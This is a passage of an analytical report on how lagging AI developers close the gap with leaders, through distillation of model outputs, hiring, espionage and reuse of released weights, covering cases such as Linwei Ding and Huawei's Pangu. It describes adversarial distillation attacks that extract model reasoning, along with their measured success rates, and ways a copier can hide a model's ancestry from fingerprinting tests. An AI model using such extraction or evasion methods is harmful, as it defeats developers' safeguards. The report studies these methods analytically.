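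On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the data distillers collected had fallen by around 90 to 99%. The figure refers to Claude's reasoning; The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Distillers may still collect many final answers or use Claude as a grader.

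OpenAI reports an even larger improvement in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which describes automated attacks that tried to recover the reasoning behind a model's earlier answer. On average, the attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. OpenAI designed both the attacks and the defences, so a distiller using different attacks might succeed more often.

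Anthropic's figure also rests on internal evaluations, and the company says it does not know how long the measures will work. A distiller that has learned to avoid detection looks the same in Anthropic's records as one that has given up. Anthropic may also see little of what customers do when they reach Claude through other companies' data centres. CNAS points out that Amazon's cloud service promises not to share users' inputs and outputs with the developers of the models it offers. The check on thinking blocks does apply there, however.

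A follower may still have plenty of data after a fall of 90 to 99%. If Alibaba had collected only 1 to 10% of its 151 million exchanges, at 10,000 tokens each, it would have had 15 to 150 billion tokens. Distilling R1 took roughly 4 billion. Matching a current leader takes far more, and Anthropic's figure may not apply equally to every lab, so this calculation shows only that the remaining data is not necessarily trivial.

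Followers can also change which model they copy. Infobae reports that Z.ai first tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, found its defences harder to beat, and switched to the older Opus 4.6. Epoch AI mentions an analysis of models' favourite words and phrases suggesting that DeepSeek once switched from OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's, though Epoch is unsure how much to trust it. If one leader protects its model, distillers may copy a competitor's instead.

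The Economist reports that Anthropic might give up about 5 to 7% of its revenue because of its measures against distillation. Anthropic itself has mentioned only significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. The token figure is consistent with Lambert's assumption of 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would put the nearly 190 million exchanges in the September report at about 1.9 trillion tokens. Anthropic says its classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, but some honest developers have had to rewrite programs that edited earlier parts of a conversation.

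### Whether followers' releases slipped

Z.ai delayed GLM-5.5, and one anonymous source blamed the delay partly on the safeguards. This is the clearest sign that the restrictions had an effect, and the only reported delay of its kind so far. Moonshot had released a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by late November.

That model was 18 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index, where K3 had ranked third in July. Some of the difference comes from the index's revision in October. Anthropic and OpenAI had also released stronger models, and the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres on 19 November. Any of these could make followers look slower even if distillation played no part.

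It is also too early to expect much, because labs keep the data they have already collected. A model that came out in November may have learned from exchanges in June. The first models trained mostly without fresh Claude reasoning will probably appear in 2027.

Including ByteDance could make that a better test. If it has really given up distillation, the new safeguards barely affect it, while the chip restrictions affect both it and its rivals. If Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai all lose ground to ByteDance over the next year, losing access to Claude's reasoning would be a more likely explanation than the chip restrictions. The test would fail if the restrictions on overseas data centres affected ByteDance much more or much less than the others.

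### The experiment that would measure it

Measuring the effect directly would require training a Chinese developer's base model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS explains that no outsider can do this because the developer has the base model and its own training data, while the distilled text is scattered across the American companies that supplied it. A full-scale run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The result might also soon be out of date, because grading a task that takes 10 million tokens to solve is a different problem from grading one that takes 10,000.

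Benchmark scores cannot replace the experiment. Chinese models do better at fixing software bugs than at solving abstract puzzles. This may be because programming skill is easier to distill, or because Chinese developers put their limited compute into programming, since customers pay for it.

Anthropic could run a smaller version. It may still have the replies it sent to accounts it later banned, and several Chinese developers publish the weights of their base models. Anthropic could fine-tune one of those models with and without the replies and compare the results. OpenAI has used a similar design to study hacking skills. It starts every run from the same pre-trained student and compares training on the text customers can see with training that adds the teacher's exact reasoning.

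An experiment like this would not measure how much a lab gained from using Claude to grade answers, build tasks or write its software. It would also need a realistic mix of data, and only Moonshot and DeepSeek know how much of Claude's text they kept. Both labs had good data of their own, so adding Claude's replies to a weak fine-tuning set would make the replies look more useful than they were to those labs.

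## People, leaks and espionage

A follower that can't collect a leader's outputs can still hire the people who built the leader's models. They know things that even good papers leave out, such as which settings worked, and which ideas failed and at what model size. They can also tell whether a sudden jump in a model's error during training will pass or ruin the run.

Knowing what failed may be the most valuable knowledge a researcher brings from another lab, because developers use most of their compute on experiments. Suppose a lab has 20 promising ideas, a fair test of each costs $2 million, and only two will work. A new hire who saw the other 18 fail elsewhere could save the lab $36 million. The actual saving would be smaller, because an idea that failed in one lab's recipe may work in another's, and a careful lab would repeat some of the tests itself.

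### Secrets and skills

Some of this knowledge can be stated very briefly. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*. He thought spies were almost certainly after them. Toner told the Senate that such secrets often amount to a few sentences and frequently move between companies and countries in researchers' heads. For example, DeepMind's published rule for how much text a model needs fits on one line, but it took hundreds of training runs to find.

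A secret is worth more to a lab with more compute. A secret technique that gives the same results with 10% less compute would save $100 million for a lab that spends $1 billion a year on compute, and $10 million for a follower with a tenth of that budget.

Other knowledge can't be conveyed in a message. The engineering skill needed for a long training run is spread across a team, its software and its habits, so a single new hire can explain how the old team worked but can't replace it.

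In the equation for the gap, a skill has a more lasting effect than a secret. The follower in the earlier table gains 5 points a year by itself, has a catch-up rate of 2 and settles 5 points behind the leader. If a new hire brings a secret that lifts it by one point at once, only 0.14 of that point remains after a year, because the follower has less left to copy and would soon have learned the secret some other way. A follower that relies on secrets therefore needs a steady supply of them. If the hire instead makes the whole team better and raises the follower's own speed from 5 points a year to 6, the gap settles at 4.5 points.

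### Who has moved

Labs don't publish figures on where their staff go, so the best data come from people's public career profiles. SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that tracks these profiles, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. For moves between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to one. Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff at the two-year mark, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Because these moves are mostly between leaders, they do more to explain why the leaders stay close to each other than why followers keep up.

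Anthropic is the strongest example of how much knowledge people can take with them when they leave a lab. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, including people who had led the work on GPT-3 and scaling laws, and it is now a leader itself. Their experience would have been much less useful without the billions of dollars Anthropic raised for compute.

Meta tried to gain the same advantage by hiring. In the summer of 2025, after Llama 4 was poorly received, it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. Its first list of recruits named 11 researchers, mostly from OpenAI and Google. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. At least two researchers returned to OpenAI within weeks. In April 2026 Epoch AI still thought it too early to judge the result, but by late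 November Meta's Muse Wonder had the same score as the third-placed model on Arena. That is the best recent evidence that hiring can bring a follower close to the leaders. However, Meta had far more compute than most followers, and Arena only measures which answers users prefer.

Some senior researchers have moved from American leaders to Chinese followers. Wu Yonghui, who had worked at Google for about 17 years, joined ByteDance in early 2025 to run its basic AI research. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI, and in December 2025 Tencent named him its chief AI scientist. Moonshot, however, had the best Chinese model in late 2026. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and did research at Google and Meta as a student. His case suggests that what people learned in America years ago may matter as much as recent hires, but one founder's career is weak evidence.

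Pay mostly draws people toward the leading labs. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for lower prices in China, pay at the American labs is roughly double. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Seven of Meta's 11 recruits had earned their first degrees in China. Followers also hire from each other. Luo Fuli, who worked on all of DeepSeek's early papers, now leads model development at Xiaomi.

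### DeepSeek's authors

If Chinese followers depended heavily on people from American leaders, we would expect to find many such people at DeepSeek. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public database of research papers, to look up the 223 people who wrote the company's first five papers. They found career records for 201 of them. Of these, 111 had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions, and 49 had been at an American one, most of them for a single year.

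A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution, where Zegart works, added DeepSeek's two latest papers. The number of authors grew to 356. Of the 271 with known careers, 145 (53.5%) had never left Chinese institutions, close to the earlier 55.2%. Ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had also never left. The 80 authors with American experience were the most cited.

Most of the American institutions on the 2025 list are universities, and many of the rest are hospitals or companies in other industries. Google appears once, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta don't appear at all. DeepSeek's authors may have learned a lot at American universities, but few seem to have learned how a leading lab trains its models by working at one.

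The data have errors in both directions. OpenAlex lists people by name, and many Chinese researchers share names. The list of American institutions includes Pfizer and Boston Children's Hospital, but those affiliations probably belong to other people. Zegart and Johnston also list Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as moving back and forth between the two countries, although profiles of him describe a career spent in China. Such mistakes make the home-trained share look too small. But the data would also miss anyone's time at a secretive lab if they never published there, which makes that share look too large.

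The Hoover researchers also stress that most of the authors who went abroad came back, and see this as a failure to keep talent. Their sample can't support that, because it started from people who had worked for a Chinese company and so left out most of those who went abroad and stayed. The Carnegie figures, which start from researchers in America, are better evidence on this point.

A career inside China can still involve an American company. Daya Guo, one of R1's core contributors, did part of his doctorate at Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, which has trained Chinese AI researchers since the late 1990s.

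### What employers can prevent

Most leading American labs are in California, where non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a competitor for some time after leaving, have been void since 1872. Since 2024, the state has also refused to enforce such clauses signed elsewhere. A researcher can therefore leave one lab and join a rival within days.

California's refusal to enforce noncompete agreements probably makes a difference. In 2006 the economists Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer found that college-educated men in California's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters in other states. Outside the computer industry, Californians moved no more than anyone else. This pattern only partly fits the law, which covers every industry, and the computer industry may simply reward changing jobs more than other industries do.

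Other places allow more restrictions on researchers changing jobs. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was barring some staff in Britain from working for competitors for up to a year, on full pay. A year is longer than most estimates of the followers' lag, so much of what those researchers knew would be out of date before they could use it. Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years if the employer compensates the employee. The Information reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company held some employees' passports, which would limit moves to foreign labs.

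Californian employers can still use confidentiality agreements and sue over stolen files. They can also share sensitive information with fewer staff. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its security after accusing DeepSeek of distillation, and that during the development of o1, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared offices. Such restrictions limit what any one person can take away, but make it harder for colleagues to help each other. Toner points out that state employment law may discourage labs from closely vetting and monitoring their staff. She wants Congress to make such checks easier without driving away the foreign researchers American labs rely on.

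### The leaked design of GPT-4

Four months after OpenAI declined to describe GPT-4's design, the research firm SemiAnalysis published what it said were the details. OpenAI has never confirmed them.

| What SemiAnalysis claimed in July 2023 | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|
| About 1.8 trillion parameters in 16 expert networks, two of which work on each token | Build many smaller expert networks instead of a single dense one |
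| About 13 trillion tokens of training text, counting repeats | Plan how much text to collect |
| About 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, or $63 million at $1 per chip-hour | Work out whether it could afford a similar run |

The figures fit together. SemiAnalysis put the parameters at work on each token at about 280 billion. At six operations per parameter per token, training would take

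6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations

and SemiAnalysis gave 2.15 × 10²⁵. That isn't proof, because someone making the numbers up could have made them agree.

The leak of GPT-4's design doesn't seem to have helped followers much. Mistral and DeepSeek both released mixture-of-experts models within about six months, but Google had published that approach years earlier. A Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, ten months after the leak. Rivals still needed the chips, the training text and a way to split work evenly among the experts. They mainly learned that the approach worked at GPT-4's size and roughly what it cost, so they had less reason to doubt their own plans.

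A hacker also got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023. The New York Times reported a year later that the hacker had read a forum where staff discussed the company's technology, but had not reached the systems that hold its models. OpenAI told its staff and board, but not the public or the FBI, because it thought the hacker was a private individual. Nobody has shown that any of the information reached a competitor.

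### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft took place at Google. Prosecutors said that Linwei Ding, a software engineer, moved more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year from May 2022. The files concerned the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains large models. In 2023, while still working at Google, Ding founded a company in Shanghai called Zhisuan. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, one of Zhisuan's documents mentioned his experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also said that an intern used Ding's identity card to make it look as if Ding was at the office while he was in China.

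In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires intent to benefit a foreign government. The U.S. Department of Justice said the trial had shown that he meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

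Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme in late 2023, but the judge was assessing his intent between May 2022 and April 2023. The judge also found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison. He is appealing his conviction (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges (Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)).

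In October the State Department went further than the court and imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. One was MiraclePlus, an investor in start-ups, which the department accused of giving Zhisuan its first money. MiraclePlus denied this (The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*), and no court has tested the claim. The sanctions were the first against Chinese companies under a 2023 American law on trade-secret theft. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry proposed similar powers of its own a week later.

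There is no public evidence that the files helped anyone build a model. Ding's lawyer told the jury that he had never used them, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). That is the defence's account, and the defence also said that Zhisuan is now defunct. Documents about Google's own chips would be hard to use without a factory able to make such chips, and Toner notes that Taiwan's TSMC has most of the world's capacity to do so. Even a few lines about how to train a model would have been easier to use than the thousands of pages about a supercomputer.

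### xAI's lawsuits

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a departing engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files about its Grok chatbot before accepting a job at the rival company OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to get xAI's secrets.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI in February 2026. xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)). In June she dismissed a revised version for good (Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). She wrote that xAI had not shown that OpenAI persuaded Li to reveal anything, or that its engineers knew he might have done so. OpenAI said that Li never worked there (Konduparty, 2026).

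Neither ruling decided whether Li took anything. xAI's suit against him was a separate case, and the law firm Beck Reed Riden published comments from February on his dilemma. If he answered xAI's questions, his answers could help a criminal case against him, but if he stayed silent, xAI could ask the court to hold that against him. xAI's claims were still allegations at the time.

Judge Lin treated asking job candidates about their previous work as a normal part of hiring, and that reasoning affects far more people than Li. Along with California's ban on non-competes, it leaves labs free to learn a great deal from a rival's former staff, as long as nobody brings files or passes on specific secrets. A court can compare two sets of files, but it can't easily tell which of a researcher's ideas came from an old job.

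### State espionage

Officials have warned about Chinese spying on AI for years. In October 2023 the security chiefs of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand appeared together in California and accused China of stealing technology, including AI, on a huge scale. China's Commerce Ministry says the country's progress in AI has nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

Expert assessments mostly concern how vulnerable labs are to theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described 38 ways to attack a lab. They concluded that labs could not yet withstand the most capable states and would need years of work and government help to do so. These findings make theft plausible but aren't evidence that it happened. In testimony in April 2026, Toner urged the FBI and the intelligence agencies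 to find out more about how Chinese companies obtain American AI technology.

Stealing a whole model would be the most valuable theft and probably the easiest to notice. Toner estimates that the weights of a leading model take up several terabytes. Copying four terabytes takes about nine hours at one gigabit per second, but 37 days if the lab limits outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing traffic. Such limits would not stop someone from leaking a secret short enough to fit in a text message.

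Thieves can also steal from a lab's suppliers. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that sells training data to leading American labs. Toner thinks much of it could be used to train advanced models, but she doesn't claim that a Chinese lab has it.

### How much people and theft carry

The number of proven cases is a poor guide to the number of thefts. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence official who tracks Chinese espionage, told The Wire China that Ding was more blatant than others, advertising Google's technology to investors around China. Someone who kept quiet would be harder to catch. Prosecutors can also suspect spying where there is none. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ended in 2022, brought a series of mostly failed cases against academics of Chinese origin.

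The lag loosely limits how much undetected theft can have helped followers. If they have stolen secrets, their scores already include the benefit, and the best Chinese models are still months behind. A lab that had the weights of a leader's current model could match it almost at once, so probably no follower has released a model built on such weights. Smaller thefts could easily go unnoticed, because scores don't show where a follower's progress comes from.

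Legal hiring probably matters more than theft, though its importance varies by follower. Hiring helped make Anthropic a leader and may have brought Meta back near the front. DeepSeek got within months of the leaders with hardly any staff who had worked for them, and ByteDance fell behind even with a senior researcher from Google. These two cases suggest that Chinese followers gain less from leaders' staff than American followers do, and probably less than they gain from leaders' models.

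Geography supports the same conclusion. An engineer who leaves OpenAI for another San Francisco company keeps the same home, friends and language, while one who moves to Hangzhou usually takes a pay cut. Researchers in the same city also tell each other things in conversations that no database records. An American lab that fell behind could recover partly by hiring its neighbours' staff, as Meta tried to do, but few of those people would go to Moonshot or Z.ai.

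## Models built on released weights

A developer that can't hire the people who trained a leading model can sometimes start from a finished model instead. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others have published their models' weights, and anyone with enough chips can download them and continue training. This skips the most expensive stage. For example, a follower that downloads DeepSeek-V3 and repeats the reasoning training that produced R1 pays only a small part of the total training cost.

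Followers reuse published models in several ways.

| What the follower does | What it takes | What it still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the design | The arrangement and sizes of the layers | A full pre-training run, with its text and chips |
| Fine-tunes | All the weights | Examples or reinforcement-learning tasks |
| Continues pre-training | All the weights | More text, often from one field, and compute |
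| Merges | The weights of several models with the same base | Almost nothing |
| Upcycles | Weights rearranged into a new design, such as a mixture of experts | Further training to make the new design work |

Merging needs no training at all. If other people have fine-tuned a base model B into W₁, W₂ and so on, a merge typically adds a share λᵢ of each one's changes to the base:

W = B + Σᵢ λᵢ(Wᵢ − B)

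Someone could combine a programming version and a mathematics version of a model this way on an ordinary computer, but the result may not keep both skills.

A developer that builds on released weights can skip pre-training, but its model inherits the base model's weaknesses. One that copies only the design and trains from scratch still needs nearly everything a leader needs.

### Yi and the Llama design

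In November 2023 the Chinese start-up 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, released a model called Yi-34B. A developer posting on Hugging Face as ehartford pointed out that its design matched that of Meta's Llama except for the names of two tensors, which are blocks of weights. Software written for Llama finds weights by name, so it did not work with Yi. 01.AI called the renaming an oversight left over from training experiments and agreed to restore Llama's names. It also told Chinese outlets that it had based its design on the proven structure of GPT (TechNode, 2023).

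In February 2024 the New York Times wrote that Lee's start-up, 01.AI, had built on Meta's technology. EleutherAI replied that the newspaper had misread the Hugging Face discussion. It said that 01.AI had followed common practice and gained no hidden innovation from Llama's design, because models differ mainly in their training data. 01.AI likewise told JosephusCheung, in *Ownership of Yi model derivatives*, that it had explicitly used Llama's architecture but that Yi was not a derivative of Llama.

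Outsiders can check such a claim when both models' weights are public. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, describe a test that needs nothing else. Each layer of a language model contains a matrix that expands its internal signal and another that shrinks it back. Multiplying the two gives a square matrix M with d rows. In any trained model, M leans towards a multiple of the identity matrix I, so that resemblance says nothing about ancestry. The test subtracts it:

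R = M − (tr(M) / d) I

where tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries. It then measures how closely the remainders R in the two models point in the same direction, and averages this over the layers. Identical models score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0.

| Compared with Llama-2-7B | Origin | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | Fine-tuned from Llama | 0.996 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Fine-tuned from Llama | 0.995 |
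| CodeLlama-7B | Long further training on code | 0.336 |
| Yi-6B | Same design, trained separately | 0.00002 |
| Six others, including Baichuan and InternLM | Same design, trained separately | −0.00005 to 0.0004 |

The test covered Yi-6B, not the 34-billion-parameter model in the dispute, but it supports 01.AI's account. The company saved design work and could use existing Llama tools, but it paid for its own pre-training.

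### The descendants of Llama and Qwen

Most developers who reuse weights say so. Nvidia fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 to make one of its Nemotron models. The community projects OpenR1 and OpenThinker turned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B into reasoning models, and DeepSeek trained Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. In September 2025 Alibaba said developers had made more than 170,000 models from its Qwen family, which by its count had already overtaken Llama on this measure.

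Such totals are rough because Hugging Face's label for a model's parent is optional and nobody verifies it. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that the site hosted 2.9 million models in July 2026, and they cite an earlier study that found no documented parent for more than 60% of models. Many of the descendants are also compressed copies or small adjustments by hobbyists. The counts show which base models people like to work with, but they are little evidence of how far the strongest followers rely on someone else's weights.

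### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Disputes arise when a developer claims to have trained a model itself. On 4 July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter mixture of experts, from Alibaba's much smaller Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), measures how widely the values in each layer's attention matrices vary, then tests how closely the pattern across layers correlates between two models. For the four kinds of attention matrix tested, the correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the 12 models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

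They also found nearly identical curves for models whose developers had openly reused weights. One was an earlier Qwen model that Alibaba had converted from a dense model into a mixture of experts. zhangxinyue (2025) reported that Huawei's published code contained a copyright notice naming the Qwen team.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied* (2025). The lab added that some of its code followed common open-source practice and that it had marked and licensed those parts properly (The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). That could explain the copyright notice without any reuse of weights. HonestAGI's analysis has since been deleted from GitHub.

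The correlation is suspicious but far from proof. In the Qwen2.5-14B comparison, each curve has only 48 points, one per layer, and two smooth curves that rise in the same places will correlate strongly whatever the cause. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, so 0.927 is less unusual than the comparison with 0.3 to 0.7 suggests.

Huawei also said that it had trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens. If the model did start from Qwen, the fingerprint must have survived all of that training, and none of HonestAGI's known cases shows that it can. Meta trained CodeLlama on about 500 billion further tokens, which cut its score on Thakur and Khoury's test to a third. The ancestry test in *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) also covers no more than 500 billion tokens. Training logs and saved early versions of the model would be much better evidence than the curves.

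### South Korea's "from scratch" rule

A South Korean company showed within a day how such records can help. The country's science ministry was running a contest among five teams to build a national foundation model, with a government budget that SemiAnalysis puts at about $350 million. Training from scratch was a criterion in the first round, and the ministry had stressed that fine-tuning a foreign model did not count (Digital Today).

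On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's entry, Solar Open 100B, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air by China's Zhipu AI. He had compared the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which rescale the signal inside each layer, and found them 96.8% similar in certain parts. The next day Upstage held a public session in Seoul and disclosed its entire training record, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, and Ko apologised.

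His figure was weak evidence from the start, because LayerNorm values are usually positive and sit close to a common average. Cosine similarity, the usual measure, compares the directions of two lists of numbers. If the values in two unrelated models average 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.18, their cosine similarity will be about

1 / (1 + 0.18²) ≈ 0.97

so two models with no connection could easily produce a figure like Ko's. Thakur and Khoury subtract the identity matrix to avoid the same mistake.

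In practice, the ministry tolerated borrowed code but not borrowed weights, even for one component. Upstage had reused some open-source code for running the model. It corrected the wording of the licence notice, and the reuse did not count against it. On 15 January the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud over the weights of its encoder, the part that converts images or other input into a form the language model can use (Inven Global, *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project*, 2026). Korean media had traced the encoder to Alibaba's Qwen, and Naver had acknowledged using an outside one. The original plan was to drop one of the five teams, but only those led by LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced (Yoo, *LG, SK, Upstage teams move to next round*, 2026).

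SemiAnalysis concludes from the contest that training a decent model from scratch may be cheaper than most people think. If so, a competent team saves less money by starting from released weights than the popularity of those weights suggests, at least when building a model well behind the leaders.

### How sure the tests are

Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that reads small samples of a model's weights over the internet and compares them with 37 known base models. They tested it on 13 models whose makers had documented the parent, and it identified the correct parent each time. It also produced no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. The true false-match rate could still be nearly 3%, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of trials.

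In Thakur and Khoury's test, the weakest descendant scores about 800 times as high as the highest-scoring unrelated model, but the formal guarantee is much weaker than that gap suggests. The test calls two models related if their score is higher than that of every independent model in a comparison group. With only seven independent models, the chance of a false match could be as high as one in eight. The score is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two models came first.

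A copier can try to hide where its model's weights came from. Shuffling the units inside each layer leaves a model's answers unchanged but removes more than 93% of the signal from a plain comparison of weights. It doesn't change Thakur and Khoury's score, because the shuffle cancels out when they multiply the two matrices. In an experiment with small networks, training the copy to reduce the signal to the level of unrelated models made it 1.5% worse, and keeping the signal reliably below that level made it 12% worse. Changing a model's shape can also hide its origin. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, which Upstage openly built in 2023 by stacking extra layers on the weights of Mistral 7B.

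Tests of this kind cannot detect distillation. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments, student models trained from fresh weights on a teacher's outputs scored 0.002, about the same as models with no connection to the teacher. A national champion could therefore train heavily on Claude's text and still pass a test of whether its model was built from scratch.

These tests also need both sets of weights, so they can't examine a model offered only as a service. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) handles such models by looking for a base model's characteristic responses in their answers. *TokenPrint* (2026) also compares models' behaviour, using 250 inputs for each, and works even when two models share no weights. Its results are leads for further investigation, not proof of ancestry.

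### American products on Chinese weights

American developers have borrowed from Chinese ones for some time. In June 2024 outsiders showed that Llama3-V, a project by Stanford students, was largely a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a Chinese model that can read images. The Chinese model was itself built on Meta's Llama 3.

The largest known case came in March 2026, when the American company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for writing code. After users spotted references to Kimi and asked for an explanation, Cursor confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026)). Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had accessed the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership (statement reproduced in Willison (2026)).

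Cursor added a great deal of its own training to the base model. Cursor executive Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the same fraction but applies it to pre-training alone. In May, Cursor released Composer 2.5, which started from the same version of Kimi K2.5. Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of that model's total compute (Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026)). If both shares refer to total compute, Cursor used three times as much compute as went into the base model for Composer 2, and nearly six times as much for Composer 2.5.

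These shares probably understate what Kimi contributed, because Cursor also didn't have to learn how to pre-train a very large model or go through the failed runs that come with learning. According to The Decoder, Cursor wanted its own model because it competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while paying for theirs. Moonshot's weights made Cursor less dependent on the American leaders.

Cursor may still depend partly on the leading labs. If Moonshot trained K2.5 on any of the text that Anthropic accuses it of collecting, Cursor's model, which is built on K2.5, learned indirectly from Claude.

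Hsiao described other launches of this kind in July. There is no comparable sign that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has built a leading model on Chinese weights, so companies that follow them seem to do most of the borrowing.

### What a downloaded model can't do

Released weights give every follower the same starting point, but going further takes additional work. Suppose leaders gain 15 points of capability a year and the best open model is 5 points behind them when it is released. A follower downloads it and spends three months on further training, which adds 3 points. The leaders gain 3.75 points in that time, so the follower ends up 5.75 points behind. To catch up in those three months, it would have to add 8.75 points, more than twice the leaders' gain.

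A follower can do better by concentrating on one field. On Cursor's own programming benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. Cursor's previous model had scored 44.2. The benchmark may favour Cursor's product, and programming is easier to train for than most work because a computer can check the results. Composer 2 may be much further behind on other tasks.

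A developer that builds on released weights also starts from a model only as good as the latest release. It can keep using weights it has already downloaded, but if nobody published a better model, the leaders in the example would be 15 points further ahead of that model after a year. The developer would have to make up the whole difference with its own training.

### Meta's turn towards closed models

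In his 2024 essay *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg argued that publishing weights protected users' privacy, let outsiders check models for safety, and let a wide community improve Meta's work. A year later, Meta was reportedly discussing whether to drop Behemoth, the largest of the open-weight Llama 4 models, in favour of a closed one. By April 2026 it reportedly planned to keep its next model, internally called Avocado, closed at least at first.

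Epoch AI estimates that the lag of open models behind closed ones hardly changed. Chinese developers had begun releasing open models before Meta changed course, so they were not responding to it. Epoch AI notes that several of them did so after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and that Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. In 2026, a company could get a strong base model from Moonshot or DeepSeek. Nvidia, which had fine-tuned Llama, now pre-trains its own Nemotron models.

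Losing one supplier of weights matters little to a company like Cursor as long as others compete to replace it. The three American leaders keep their best models closed, so slowing them down would not directly cut off the supply of good weights. It could do so indirectly, by slowing the Chinese labs that now publish the best open weights.

Those labs can also stop releasing weights for their own reasons, as Alibaba has done with Qwen 4. If Moonshot and DeepSeek did the same, developers who lack the resources to pre-train a model would have to use older weights or pay for access to someone else's model.

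## What followers invent themselves

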